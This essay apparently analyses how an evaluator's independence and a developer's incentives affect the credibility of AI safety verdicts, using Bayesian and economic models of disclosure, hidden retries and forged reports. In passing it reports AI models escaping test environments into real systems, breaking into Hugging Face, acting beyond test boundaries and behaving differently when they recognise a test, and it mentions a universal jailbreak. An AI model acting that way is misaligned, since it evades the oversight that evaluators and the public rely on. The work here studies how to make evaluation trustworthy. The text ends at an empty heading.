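# How the independence of safety evaluators affects the credibility of their verdicts

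## What a safety verdict is and what makes it believable

A safety evaluation is an attempt to find out whether an AI system could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Evaluators usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026), though some evaluations examine a company's safety procedures instead. The evaluator then reports a verdict, normally on a particular claim. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI companies, gives the example "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The simplest verdict is a pass or a fail.

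A safety verdict involves three parties. The developer is the company that builds the system. The evaluator, who may work inside or outside the developer, runs or reviews the test and reports the verdict. The audience is everyone who acts on the verdict, including regulators, customers, investors and the public. Because the audience can seldom repeat the test and often cannot see the data, it has to decide how much to believe the verdict based on what it knows about the evaluator.

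A pass is also weaker evidence of safety than the word suggests. In guidance from May 2026, OpenAI pointed out that a model's performance depends on the tools and software around it, so a useful report has to state which claim the test setup was meant to check. The British government's evaluators at UK AISI went further in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, where they thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

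### Who the evaluators are

A new model's developer is usually the first to evaluate it. Internal teams check whether the model has crossed some threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the company's safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping this work internal because these teams know their systems and how they built them, and for adding outside evaluators because they bring other methods, specialist knowledge and independence.

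The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Barnes thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations and, having been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and now also lists incident investigations among its work. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.

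Commercial firms do this work too. The Axios reporter Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI complained to Curi that many existing evaluations measure little besides performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes insecure software. Accenture, a consultancy, entered the field in September 2026 with an agreement to place evaluators inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

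The British government has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). State evaluators can draw on national-security knowledge that nonprofits and consultancies lack.

Several of these evaluators may test the same model. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, asked OpenAI about testing before the release of its o3 model, the company named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. OpenAI added that it reports on the findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant" (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

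The worth of such verdicts became a pressing question in autumn 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which describes both incidents. OpenAI (2026) had also reported that two outside testing partners saw its models act beyond the boundaries of their tests. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers their terms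 weaker than Altman's promise. Six companies had also signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside auditing, and on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The audience can therefore expect many more outside verdicts, from evaluators mostly chosen by the developers themselves.

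### Testing a model and reviewing the evidence

An evaluator can reach a verdict in two ways, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, calls fact generation and evidence analysis. An evaluator generates facts when it runs the model, attacks its safeguards and records what happens. It analyses evidence when it takes facts from elsewhere, mostly from the developer, and judges what they imply about the risk. Shlegeris finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing don't distinguish between the two.

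Shlegeris classifies the dangerous-capability tests of METR and UK AISI as fact generation, along with CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models counts as evidence analysis, and METR's Frontier Risk Report counts as both. The two jobs require such different skills that Shlegeris doubts whether one organisation should do both. Someone good at breaking into a company's network may not be good at weighing forty pages of argument about what a model might do next year.

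This distinction affects credibility because it determines whose honesty the audience must trust. If an outside evaluator ran the test, the audience relies on that evaluator's skill and honesty, and on the developer having supplied the right version of the model. If the evaluator only reviewed evidence, the audience also relies on the developer for the facts. A reviewer with nothing to gain can reason correctly and still be misled if the developer supplied only selected evidence. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of test designs cannot catch mistakes in how the developer ran the tests, and that documents describe the system as its makers intended it, which may differ from the system as it runs. Shlegeris expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts in the period of greatest risk, so this reliance on developers is likely to last.

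Some verdicts rest on confidential material that the audience never sees. The evaluator studies it and reports, in effect, that things look all right. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult, since it lets a company show its records to someone without showing them to its competitors. But readers can't check the reasoning behind such a verdict and have to rely on the evaluator, so a stake in the outcome damages the evaluator's credibility most in these cases.

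Outsiders also do work that doesn't produce an outside verdict. The Forum lists "supplementation" among the uses of third parties, meaning that they add expertise or labor to the developer's own assessment. A biologist who helps a company write better test questions may make the company's verdict much better, but the company still reaches that verdict itself.

### Competence, independence and credibility

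Competence is the ability to find the truth, which depends on skill, time, money and access. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model before release, it got four of the five business days OpenAI had agreed to, and cut back the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. Evaluators can also lack money. One told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that to test properly whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Even evaluators with enough time and money face another problem, since several researchers told NPR that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

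An evaluator is independent if it has no stake in the verdict and is not controlled by anyone who does. A stake is anything the evaluator gains or loses depending on the verdict, such as a fee, a future contract, a friendship or shares in the company. Independence comes in degrees. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) asks whether the developer controls which systems the evaluator may examine, which questions it may ask and how much of the findings is published. In a public letter of 18 September 2026, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 AI researchers proposed that, at a minimum, an evaluator inside an AI company should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them or take any reward that depends on its findings. These conditions mostly concern money and ownership, not the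 kinds of control the Center asks about, so an evaluator could meet every condition AFP quotes and still have the developer pick the model version and edit the report.

Competence and independence are hard to separate in practice, because a developer that sets the evaluator's timetable also limits how much the evaluator can discover. The distinction still matters, since an evaluator with four days to work and no stake in the result needs a different remedy from one with a year and a large consulting contract with the developer.

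A verdict's credibility is how much it should change the beliefs of an audience that knows the evaluator's incentives. This is different from the evaluator's reputation. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had a good reputation and the skill to read Enron's accounts. But it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Investors trusted Andersen's verdicts more than they should have.

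UK AISI attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in six hours of expert work found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards generally. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own campaign of outside attacks had confirmed the fix. UK AISI could not properly test the final version, so although it was competent and independent, it had no verdict on the system people would use. OpenAI was also competent and did give a verdict, but it had an obvious stake in that verdict. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word. That is right, but an interested party's word is still worth something, and one can estimate roughly how much.

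A developer's report on its own models is sometimes very credible. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems, the news was against its own interest, and few readers would find the admission less believable because it came from Anthropic. A verdict can therefore be credible even if the evaluator isn't independent. The evaluator does need some competence, because a test that sorts models no better than a coin toss gives the audience no reason to change its mind, however neutral the evaluator is.

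### How far a verdict should move belief

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of danger after the verdict = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this verdict if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of getting it if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of danger unchanged, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio above 1 raises them. The larger the factor by which the ratio differs from 1, the more credible the verdict. Credibility in this sense is a property of the verdict, not the evaluator, so the same evaluator's fails may deserve great weight and its passes almost none.

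Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and an honest test passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 4. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 10/90, or one ninth, which lowers the odds to 1 to 36, a probability of about 2.7%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9, which raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

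Now give the evaluator a reason to please the developer, and let it turn half of its fails into passes. It passes 95% of safe models (the original 90% and half of the remaining 10%) and 55% of dangerous ones (the original 10% and half of the remaining 90%). The likelihood ratio of a pass is now 55/95, about 0.58, and a pass lowers the probability of danger only to about 12.6%. The ratio of a fail is 45/5, which is still 9. For 1,000 models the figures are these:

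| Evaluator and verdict | Safe models | Dangerous models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, pass | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Honest, fail | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| Shading, pass | 760 | 110 | 12.6% |
| Shading, fail | 40 | 90 | 69% |

A bias towards passing therefore makes passes less believable but doesn't change how believable fails are. The audience also gets only half as many warnings, and 110 dangerous models pass instead of 20. If the evaluator turned every fail into a pass, a pass would leave the probability that a model is dangerous at 20%, where it started.

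The result for fails assumes that the evaluator suppresses them without regard to whether the model is dangerous. An evaluator that suppresses mainly doubtful fails, most of them false alarms, makes its remaining fails stronger evidence of danger, while one that suppresses its worst findings makes them weaker evidence. If the 130 suppressed fails in the example belonged to 120 dangerous models and 10 safe ones, a remaining fail would mean a 46% chance of danger instead of 69%.

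A bias towards failing weakens the evidence from fails, not from passes. If the evaluator had turned half of its passes into fails, a pass would still lower the probability to 2.7%, but a fail would raise it only to about 30%. Curi reports that critics fault people at METR for their ties to AI companies and also for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear a catastrophe from AI. Closeness to the companies would be a reason to discount METR's passes, while a disposition to expect catastrophe would be a reason to discount its fails.

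Weak testing can make a pass as unreliable as bias does. An honest evaluator in a hurry might pass 90% of safe models but also half of the dangerous ones. A model it passes still has a 12.2% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as one passed by the shading evaluator, and a fail raises the chance only to 56%. More days of testing would help this evaluator but would do little for one that already knows a model is dangerous and prefers not to report it.

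All of this assumes that readers know what kind of evaluator they are dealing with, and usually they do not. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of published evaluation reports, found that most of them left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be honest or to turn half of its fails into passes. After a pass, the probability of danger is then about 8.1%, three times what it would be if the reader knew the evaluator was honest. Readers will therefore discount an honest evaluator's passes as much as a dishonest one's, unless the honest evaluator can give them a way to tell the two apart.

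## When a developer's own test results should be believed

A developer's assurance that it tested its model honestly does not show that it did, because a dishonest developer would give the same assurance. The audience can still learn something from what the developer chose to test, what it published and what it left out. How much depends on what the developer is free to do. A developer that can only stay silent about bad results can mislead the audience far less than one that can also repeat a test in secret or alter the report.

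### What silence reveals

Suppose a developer can withhold a test result but can't forge one. If the result is bad, publishing nothing may not help the developer. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why, with an argument that economists call unravelling.

Suppose a test gives each model a safety score from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. Customers know that every developer has a score, and every developer wants customers to think its score is high. If nobody published, customers would expect the average, 3, from everyone, so a developer with a 5 would rather publish. Customers then know that a silent developer has at most a 4 and expect 2.5, so a developer with a 4 does better by publishing too. That lowers the expectation to 2, and developers with a 3 publish. Customers now expect 1.5 from a silent developer, so those with a 2 publish as well.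 Only developers with a 1 are left, and customers treat silence as a 1.

The drug industry's record suggests that a ban on forgery is not enough to make self-tests informative, because developers can still withhold results. Herresthal (2022) recalls in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that critics accused GlaxoSmithKline of holding back data that suggested a link between its antidepressant Paxil and suicidal behaviour in teenagers, and that a Cochrane review concluded that Roche had withheld trial data on its influenza drug Tamiflu.

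One weak premise of the unravelling argument is that the audience knows the developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops when a silent developer might have nothing to disclose. Take again the honest test that errs 10% of the time, in a population where 20% of models are dangerous. If only half of developers run the test, and those whose models fail say nothing, a silent developer's model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, because the silent group includes untested models as well as failed ones. A model that failed has a 69% chance, so its developer gains a good deal by staying silent. If nine in ten developers ran the test, a silent developer's model would have a 54% chance of being dangerous, and a developer whose model failed would gain much less by staying silent.

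This problem is worse in AI than in the example, because a developer may run dozens of evaluations, and customers who see a good score on one don't know how many others there were. A developer may also have a good reason to stay silent, since publishing the details of a biological weapons test may be dangerous.

The other weak premise is that the audience assumes the worst. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game much like the one above. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, so unravelling stopped partway. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and on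 average their expectations were correct. Many receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. If receivers guess 2 whenever they see nothing, a sender with a 1 can raise the guess by a full point by hiding it.

Jin and her co-authors found this excess trust where receivers got no repeated feedback. AI customers get little feedback too, because a customer who trusts a silent developer will rarely find out what the developer knew unless the model later causes harm and an investigation reveals it. Professional readers such as regulators may be more suspicious than laboratory subjects, but they don't get much feedback either.

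### When the developer picks the test

A developer that chooses its own test can tilt the evidence even if it publishes every result. The standard theory of this is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011. In their theory, the sender (here, the developer) may choose any test but must commit in advance to that test and to reporting its result truthfully, an assumption called full commitment. The audience knows exactly how the test works and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

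Imagine a regulator that approves a model only if the chance of danger is 5% or less. Without evidence it rejects everything, since 20% of models are dangerous. With a perfect test it approves the 80% that are safe. The developer wants approval whatever the truth, and it can do better than a perfect test. It should choose a test that passes every safe model and also some dangerous ones, up to the point where the regulator would stop trusting a pass. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and pass. If *d* dangerous models also pass, the regulator still approves as long as

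*d* / (800 + *d*) ≤ 0.05

which allows *d* to be about 42. The best test for the developer therefore passes 42 of the 200 dangerous models, or 21% of them, and the regulator approves 84.2% of all models instead of 80%.

The developer has deceived nobody here. The regulator knows that one approved model in twenty is dangerous and approves anyway, because that is exactly its limit. But it gets nothing from the arrangement. A limit of 5% implies that wrongly approving one dangerous model does as much harm as approving 19 safe ones does good. Counting each safe approval as +1 and each dangerous one as −19, the regulator's position for 1,000 models is as follows:

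| Evidence | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Regulator's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's best test | 800 | 42 | 0 |
| Honest test with 10% errors | 720 | 20 | 340 |
| Perfect test | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The developer's test makes fewer mistakes than the honest one, 42 against 100, but it is less useful to the regulator because all of its mistakes are of the more harmful kind. A test's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it serves its audience's interests.

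A real developer can't tune a safety test so finely, but it can choose how hard its staff try to draw out dangerous behaviour and where to set the pass mark. Both choices shift the test's errors towards wrongly passing models. The theory also assumes that the developer doesn't yet know whether its model is dangerous. If it does know, its choice of test may be a clue to what it knows.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, show that a developer can do nearly as well without committing to a test in advance. They study a company that gathers evidence bit by bit, in public, and decides at each moment whether to continue. The company stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. If the evidence turns bad, it continues in the hope of a recovery. When testing is quick and cheap, the outcome is almost exactly the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory.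 In the example, the evidence reaches the 5% limit for 84.2% of models. Publishing all the results doesn't prevent this, because the bias comes from the decision to stop.

Testing costs change the outcome, but the regulator's net gain is still zero. A company that pays for its tests gives up when the prospects look poor. If it gives up once the chance that its model is dangerous reaches 50%, the regulator approves about 667 models in 1,000, of which 33 are dangerous, and 167 safe models never reach the market.

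A regulator can protect itself by demanding stronger evidence. If it could announce and hold to a limit of 1% on the chance that a model is dangerous, the developer would have to keep testing until the evidence met that limit. With cheap testing, all 800 safe models would still be approved but only 8 dangerous ones, for a net gain of about 646. But the limit is hard to keep. Once a developer presents evidence that puts the chance of danger at 4%, the regulator does better to approve the model than to reject it, and a developer that foresees this will stop testing at that point.

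Henry and Ottaviani find that when tests are costly, a stricter standard makes companies abandon their research sooner, so a regulator that fixes its standard in advance should set it somewhat lower than it would case by case. They also find that if testing is expensive enough, society can do better by letting the company decide when to stop. However, their measure of society's welfare includes the company's profit, and a regulator concerned only with safety would weigh these options differently.

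### Hidden retries

A developer has more room to mislead when nobody sees how often it tested. The honest test passes a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the developer runs it ten times, independently and in secret, a dangerous model's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. If the developer publishes one pass and drops the other results, a reader who takes it for a single attempt will estimate a 2.7% chance that the model is dangerous, when the correct figure is 14%.

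Even three attempts are enough to push the risk after a published pass over the regulator's limit. The risk is 4.6% with two attempts, just inside the limit, and 6.4% with three. This can happen without bad faith. A team that reruns every failed test because it reasonably suspects a setup error, but accepts every pass without checking, gives each failing model another chance to pass.

The figure of 65% assumes that the attempts are independent, and repeated runs of one test on one model often aren't. If the test misses a danger because none of its questions cover it, running it again will give the same wrong result. If the test catches a dangerous model once, it will usually catch it again. Retries help a developer most when each one changes something, such as the wording of the questions, the tools the model may use or the way staff score the answers. A developer can easily justify any of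 these changes as an improvement.

Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic private experimentation*, find that an audience that suspects hidden retries can still learn from the results if the test is accurate enough and the audience asks for enough favourable results, because retries cost money. A safe model needs 5.6 attempts on average to collect five passes on the honest test, and a dangerous one needs 50. If an attempt costs $1 million and approval is worth $20 million, the developer of a dangerous model will usually give up long before the fifth pass. If approval is worth $1 billion, the developer can afford to go on, and the regulator would have to ask for more than 100 passes before the average cost exceeded the value of approval. Felgenhauer and Schulte also show that when the audience can take in only a limited number of results, high enough stakes make persuasion impossible,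 even for a developer whose model is safe.

High stakes have the opposite effect if developers can also make the test more accurate. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender design each experiment. They conclude that the audience gets better information when experiments are private than when they are public, and that its decisions improve as the sender's stakes rise. A version of the regulator's example shows how this can happen. Take a test that passes every safe model and a share *x* of dangerous ones. After a fail, the developer knows that its model is dangerous, and another secret attempt would succeed with probability *x*. The attempt is worthwhile if *x* times the value of approval exceeds its cost. A sceptical regulator therefore believes a pass only if *x* is so small that retrying wouldn't pay. With attempts at $1 million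 and approval worth $20 million, *x* must be 5% or less, and a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. With approval worth $1 billion, *x* must be 0.1% or less, and the chance falls to about 0.025%.

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) reaches a related result. A sender whose research effort is hidden has to do more research to prove its honesty than one whose effort is visible, and in equilibrium it discloses everything it found. The extra research is a burden on the sender but may benefit the public.

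These results are comforting only if the audience is as suspicious as the theory requires and an accurate enough test exists. Experiments by Jin and her co-authors suggest that many people aren't that suspicious, and nobody has a test that passes only one in a thousand dangerous AI models. With the tests now available, the pessimistic result of Felgenhauer and Schulte seems the better guide, because a lot of money is at stake, a regulator can read only so many reports, and a pass that the developer secretly selected proves little.

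### Reports that someone may have altered

So far we have assumed that every published result is real. The remaining danger is that someone changes the report before it reaches the audience. A manager may pressure the safety team to soften a finding, or the developer may replace a fail with a pass. If the audience were certain that this happens, the report would be worthless to them, but usually they only suspect it.

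*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an audience that suspects a study's results may have been manipulated. A sender publicly commissions a study, and with some known probability the institution carries it out as announced. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and releases whatever message it likes. The audience sees the message but doesn't know whether it came from the announced study. If the institution is fully independent, the model reduces to Bayesian persuasion, in which the study is always carried out as announced, and if it has no independence, the model reduces to cheap talk, in which the sender is free to say anything.

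For the regulator with the 5% limit, a 10% chance of alteration means that at least 10% of dangerous models pass, because an altered report is always a pass. The developer can make up for this by commissioning a stricter test, one that passes about 12% of dangerous models instead of 21%. Out of every 1,000 models, 42 dangerous ones still pass, and the regulator still approves 84.2% of the total. As the chance of alteration rises, the test has to become stricter, and at about 21% it has to be perfect. Above that, no test the developer commissions can bring the chance that a passed model is dangerous down to 5%, so approvals drop from 84.2% to zero.

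Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sudden drop of this sort is possible whenever the sender's interests conflict with the audience's in at least some states of the world. A small scandal could therefore be enough to make the regulator stop approving a developer that is already near the threshold. The regulator can also tolerate less doubt about the developer's honesty when the test is imperfect. With the honest test that errs 10% of the time, the regulator stops approving once the chance of alteration passes about 10%.

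An audience can sometimes benefit from having less reason to trust a report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can invest a lot, a little or nothing. If the bank is fully independent, the leader asks for a vague report that is right three times in four, and the firm earns an expected profit of 1/4, no more than it would without any report. If the bank resists pressure only two times in three, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to invest heavily, so the leader has to ask for a fully revealing one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is any weaker, even a fully revealing report won't persuade the firm to invest heavily, so the leader settles for saying nothing useful and the firm's expected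 profit falls back to 1/4.

The gain from a little distrust depends on the middle option. With a fully independent bank, the leader's bad news is still good enough for a small investment, so the leader benefits from keeping it vague. A regulator that can only approve or reject gives the developer no such reason to be vague, so a little distrust doesn't help the regulator. A regulator that could also allow a limited release, say to a few hundred vetted customers, might get franker reports from a developer it half trusts than from one it trusts completely. Aiming for this would be risky, because slightly less trust than that can destroy the report's value for both sides.

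### Verdicts against the developer's interest

A developer that wants a pass may hide results, retry tests or alter reports to get one, but it has no reason to turn a pass into a fail. When it publishes a fail, the result almost certainly comes from a real test. In the example with altered reports, a fail means the model is certainly dangerous, however much the regulator distrusts the developer. The audience should act on a published fail without waiting for an outsider to confirm it.

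This reasoning depends on a failed test hurting the developer, and some failures don't. A developer can admit minor faults to make its passing results on serious matters look more honest. It can also report a danger that helps promote the model. For example, a finding that a model can break into well-defended networks is alarming, but it also shows that the model is very good with computers.

Competition gives developers another motive to distort their evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a conference paper from 2026, describes two rival laboratories, each with a private system that warns of danger from future AI. Each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory benefits if its warning frightens the rival into slowing down, whether or not the warning is true, and the rival knows this. In the model, a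 laboratory that discloses selectively to make a warning seem more severe can undermine trust in all the evidence the two share. Fear of losing the race also leads both laboratories to require too high a level of risk before they act, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

Even modest suspicion can weaken a warning considerably. Suppose a rival thinks there is one chance in four that a laboratory would announce a fail whatever its test had shown. An announced fail then raises the rival's estimate of the chance of danger to only 42%, rather than the 69% it would reach if it fully trusted the laboratory. The paper's remedy is verification, because a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself. Unfortunately, this favours warnings about dangers that both laboratories are about to discover anyway. The leader's warning about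 something its rival can't yet build or test would help most but is the hardest to believe.

When a developer reports that its own model failed a safety test, readers have to ask who would act on the result and whether the developer would welcome that action. Anthropic reported that models had entered other organisations' systems, and it had little to gain from the closer supervision this report was likely to bring. A developer's announcement that all laboratories must soon stop for safety's sake would deserve more scrutiny if that developer were ahead, since a general halt would preserve its lead.

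### What would make self-tests believable

In medicine and the social sciences, researchers guard against hidden retries by registering a study before they run it, so that readers can later compare what they planned with what they reported. A useful registration for a test of an AI model would specify the exact version of the model, the tools it may use, the questions, the scoring rule, the threshold for passing, and the number of attempts. If any of these were left open, the developer could change it and retry without readers knowing.

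If readers know how much testing a developer did, they can get it to disclose most of its results without a law that requires it. Henry and Ottaviani note that their results would be the same if the company saw its findings in private, so long as it could prove those it disclosed and the audience could see how long the research had lasted. This is because of unravelling, in which readers assume that withheld results are bad, so developers with good results disclose them. If the register shows ten runs and the developer publishes one pass, readers can assume the other nine were fails. With independent runs of the honest test, that would make the model almost certainly dangerous, so a developer with good results would publish them all. A disclosure law would still help readers who don't suspect that unpublished results are bad.

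Herresthal shows that requiring a company to report all its test results can leave both the company and the regulator worse off when the product is already on the market. In her model, the company cares about safety, but less than the regulator does. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 released models are dangerous, that the regulator withdraws a model when the chance of danger exceeds 25%, and that the company would do so only above 60%. A further study would prove 100 models dangerous and 640 safe. It would be inconclusive for the other 260, leaving each with a 38% chance of being dangerous. If the company has to publish the results, it will lose those 260 models, which it would rather keep. It is therefore better off not running the study, and all 200 dangerous models stay in use. If it can keep the results private, it will run the study and withdraw the 100 models proved dangerous. The regulator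 can then infer that the 900 still on sale each have an 11% chance of being dangerous, and leave them on the market.

The result reverses when the company's standards are close to the regulator's. The company would then run the study anyway, and secrecy would only let it hide findings. Which case fits a given AI developer is hard to tell, though a developer in a close race has an obvious reason to tolerate more danger than its regulator does. But the harm in Herresthal's argument comes from studies that are never run, and it arises only if the regulator would leave the product on the market without them. A rule that allows a model's release only after a registered test would stop developers from skipping the test. Where developers may release models without approval, registration alone might well reduce testing.

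Registering the questions publicly also has a weakness, because a developer that knows them can train its model to do well on them. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can in general induce a developer to improve on the tasks left out of it. They recommend drawing the tasks at random from a larger private set, so that the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. However, a small draw gives a noisy score, and larger or repeated draws gradually reveal the set. For safety tests, the sensible course is to register the procedure publicly but keep the questions secret until the test, which requires someone other than the developer to hold them.

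Finally, registration increases the temptation to forge. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) considers a researcher whose claim has a 50% chance of being true and whose experiments give the right answer 80% of the time. Publishing a true claim is worth 1 to the researcher and a false one 0.7. An experiment costs 0.15, and forging a result costs 0.75, which can include the expected punishment. Without registration, the researcher runs up to four experiments and gives up if all of them fail, because the claim is then so likely to be false that forgery isn't worthwhile. With registration, the researcher gets only one attempt. If it fails, the claim still has a 20% chance of being true, which makes forging a result just worthwhile. Quality, measured as the probability of publishing a true claim minus that of publishing a false one, falls from 0.204 without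 registration to 0 with it.

This assumes that people forge results more readily when they still half believe their claim. Felgenhauer cites an experiment in which subjects misreported a bad outcome more often when good outcomes were more common. The assumption seems plausible for developers too, since a team convinced its model is safe will find it easy to explain away one bad result.

In the same example, a small increase in the cost of forgery may be enough to fix the problem. If forgery cost 0.77 instead of 0.75, the researcher would no longer forge after the first failure. It would run its one registered experiment and report the result, and quality would rise to 0.3, better than without registration. A developer's incentives are far larger, so the penalty has to be larger too. If approval is worth $1 billion and an investigator would catch one forgery in ten, only a penalty above $10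 billion removes the expected profit. Raising the chance of detection to one in two lowers that to $2 billion. To detect forgery, someone outside the company needs the right to read records of every test run, and the developer must not be able to edit those records.

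## What the choice of test or tester reveals

Whoever chooses a test may already know roughly how it will turn out, even if the test is registered before it runs. The Paris School of Economics (2021) gives the example of a drug company that must register a trial and publish the results accurately, but has collected its own data on the drug before registering. AI developers are often in the same position. Their staff have usually worked with a model for some time before formal safety tests begin, and may have a fair idea of where it would fail. When a developer proposes a particular test or outside evaluator, the audience has reason to ask why it picked that one.

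### The informed-principal problem

Economists call the party that sets the rules of an interaction the principal, and the parties that act under those rules the agents. The set of rules, such as a contract, an auction or a testing procedure, is called a mechanism. Standard theory assumes that the principal has no relevant secrets when it chooses the mechanism. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, considered a principal that does have secrets. The rules it wants may depend on what it knows, but it can conceal that knowledge only by proposing the same rules whatever it knows.

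*Neo-Optimum* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2025) points out that a buyer may pay more for a product with a warranty both because the warranty is worth something and because the offer makes the buyer think better of the product. The seller can't take the buyer's beliefs as given when working out the best contract, because those beliefs depend on which contract the seller offers.

The kind of secret matters too. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, studied secrets that don't directly affect the agent, such as what it costs a seller to part with the goods. They found that the principal almost always does better than it would if the agent knew the secret. In 1992 they studied secrets that do directly affect the agent, such as the quality of the goods. An AI model's danger is a secret of this second kind.

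In a job-market example from Mylovanov and Tröger, a productive worker is worth 100 to an employer and an unproductive one 60, and only the worker knows which she is. A productive worker can prove herself by offering to do so much work that an unproductive one wouldn't copy the offer even for a wage of 100. By their formula, this leaves her with 76 after the burden of the extra work. If she offers nothing special, she gets the average wage. That average is 72 when 30% of workers are productive, so she does better to prove herself, but it rises to 80 when half are productive, and then she does better to keep quiet. Someone with good news may therefore not bother to prove it if the audience is already fairly optimistic, and the same thing happens with safety tests.

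### Why a proposal may reveal nothing

Myerson's inscrutability principle holds that a principal never needs to reveal what it knows through its proposal. Suppose developers with safe models would propose test A and developers with dangerous models would propose test B. They could all instead propose the same procedure, in which everyone first agrees to the rules and the developer then tells the evaluator whether to run A or B. Each developer picks the test it would have proposed, so the outcomes are the same as before. But the proposal now reveals nothing, because every developer makes it.

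Choices can still matter. In the combined procedure, the developer reveals the information a step later, by picking A or B. The principle also doesn't cover how the audience would react to a proposal that nobody makes. Every developer may be proposing the same lax test only because the audience would take any other proposal as a sign of trouble.

The argument also holds only if the combined procedure is available. Perez-Richet (2014), in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, notes that the general argument fails when the set of tests is restricted. In his setting, all senders can still be assumed to make the same choice, but only because a sender with bad news always wants to imitate one with good news. If imitation is hard enough, the choice can reveal whether the sender has good or bad news.

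### A costly outside test

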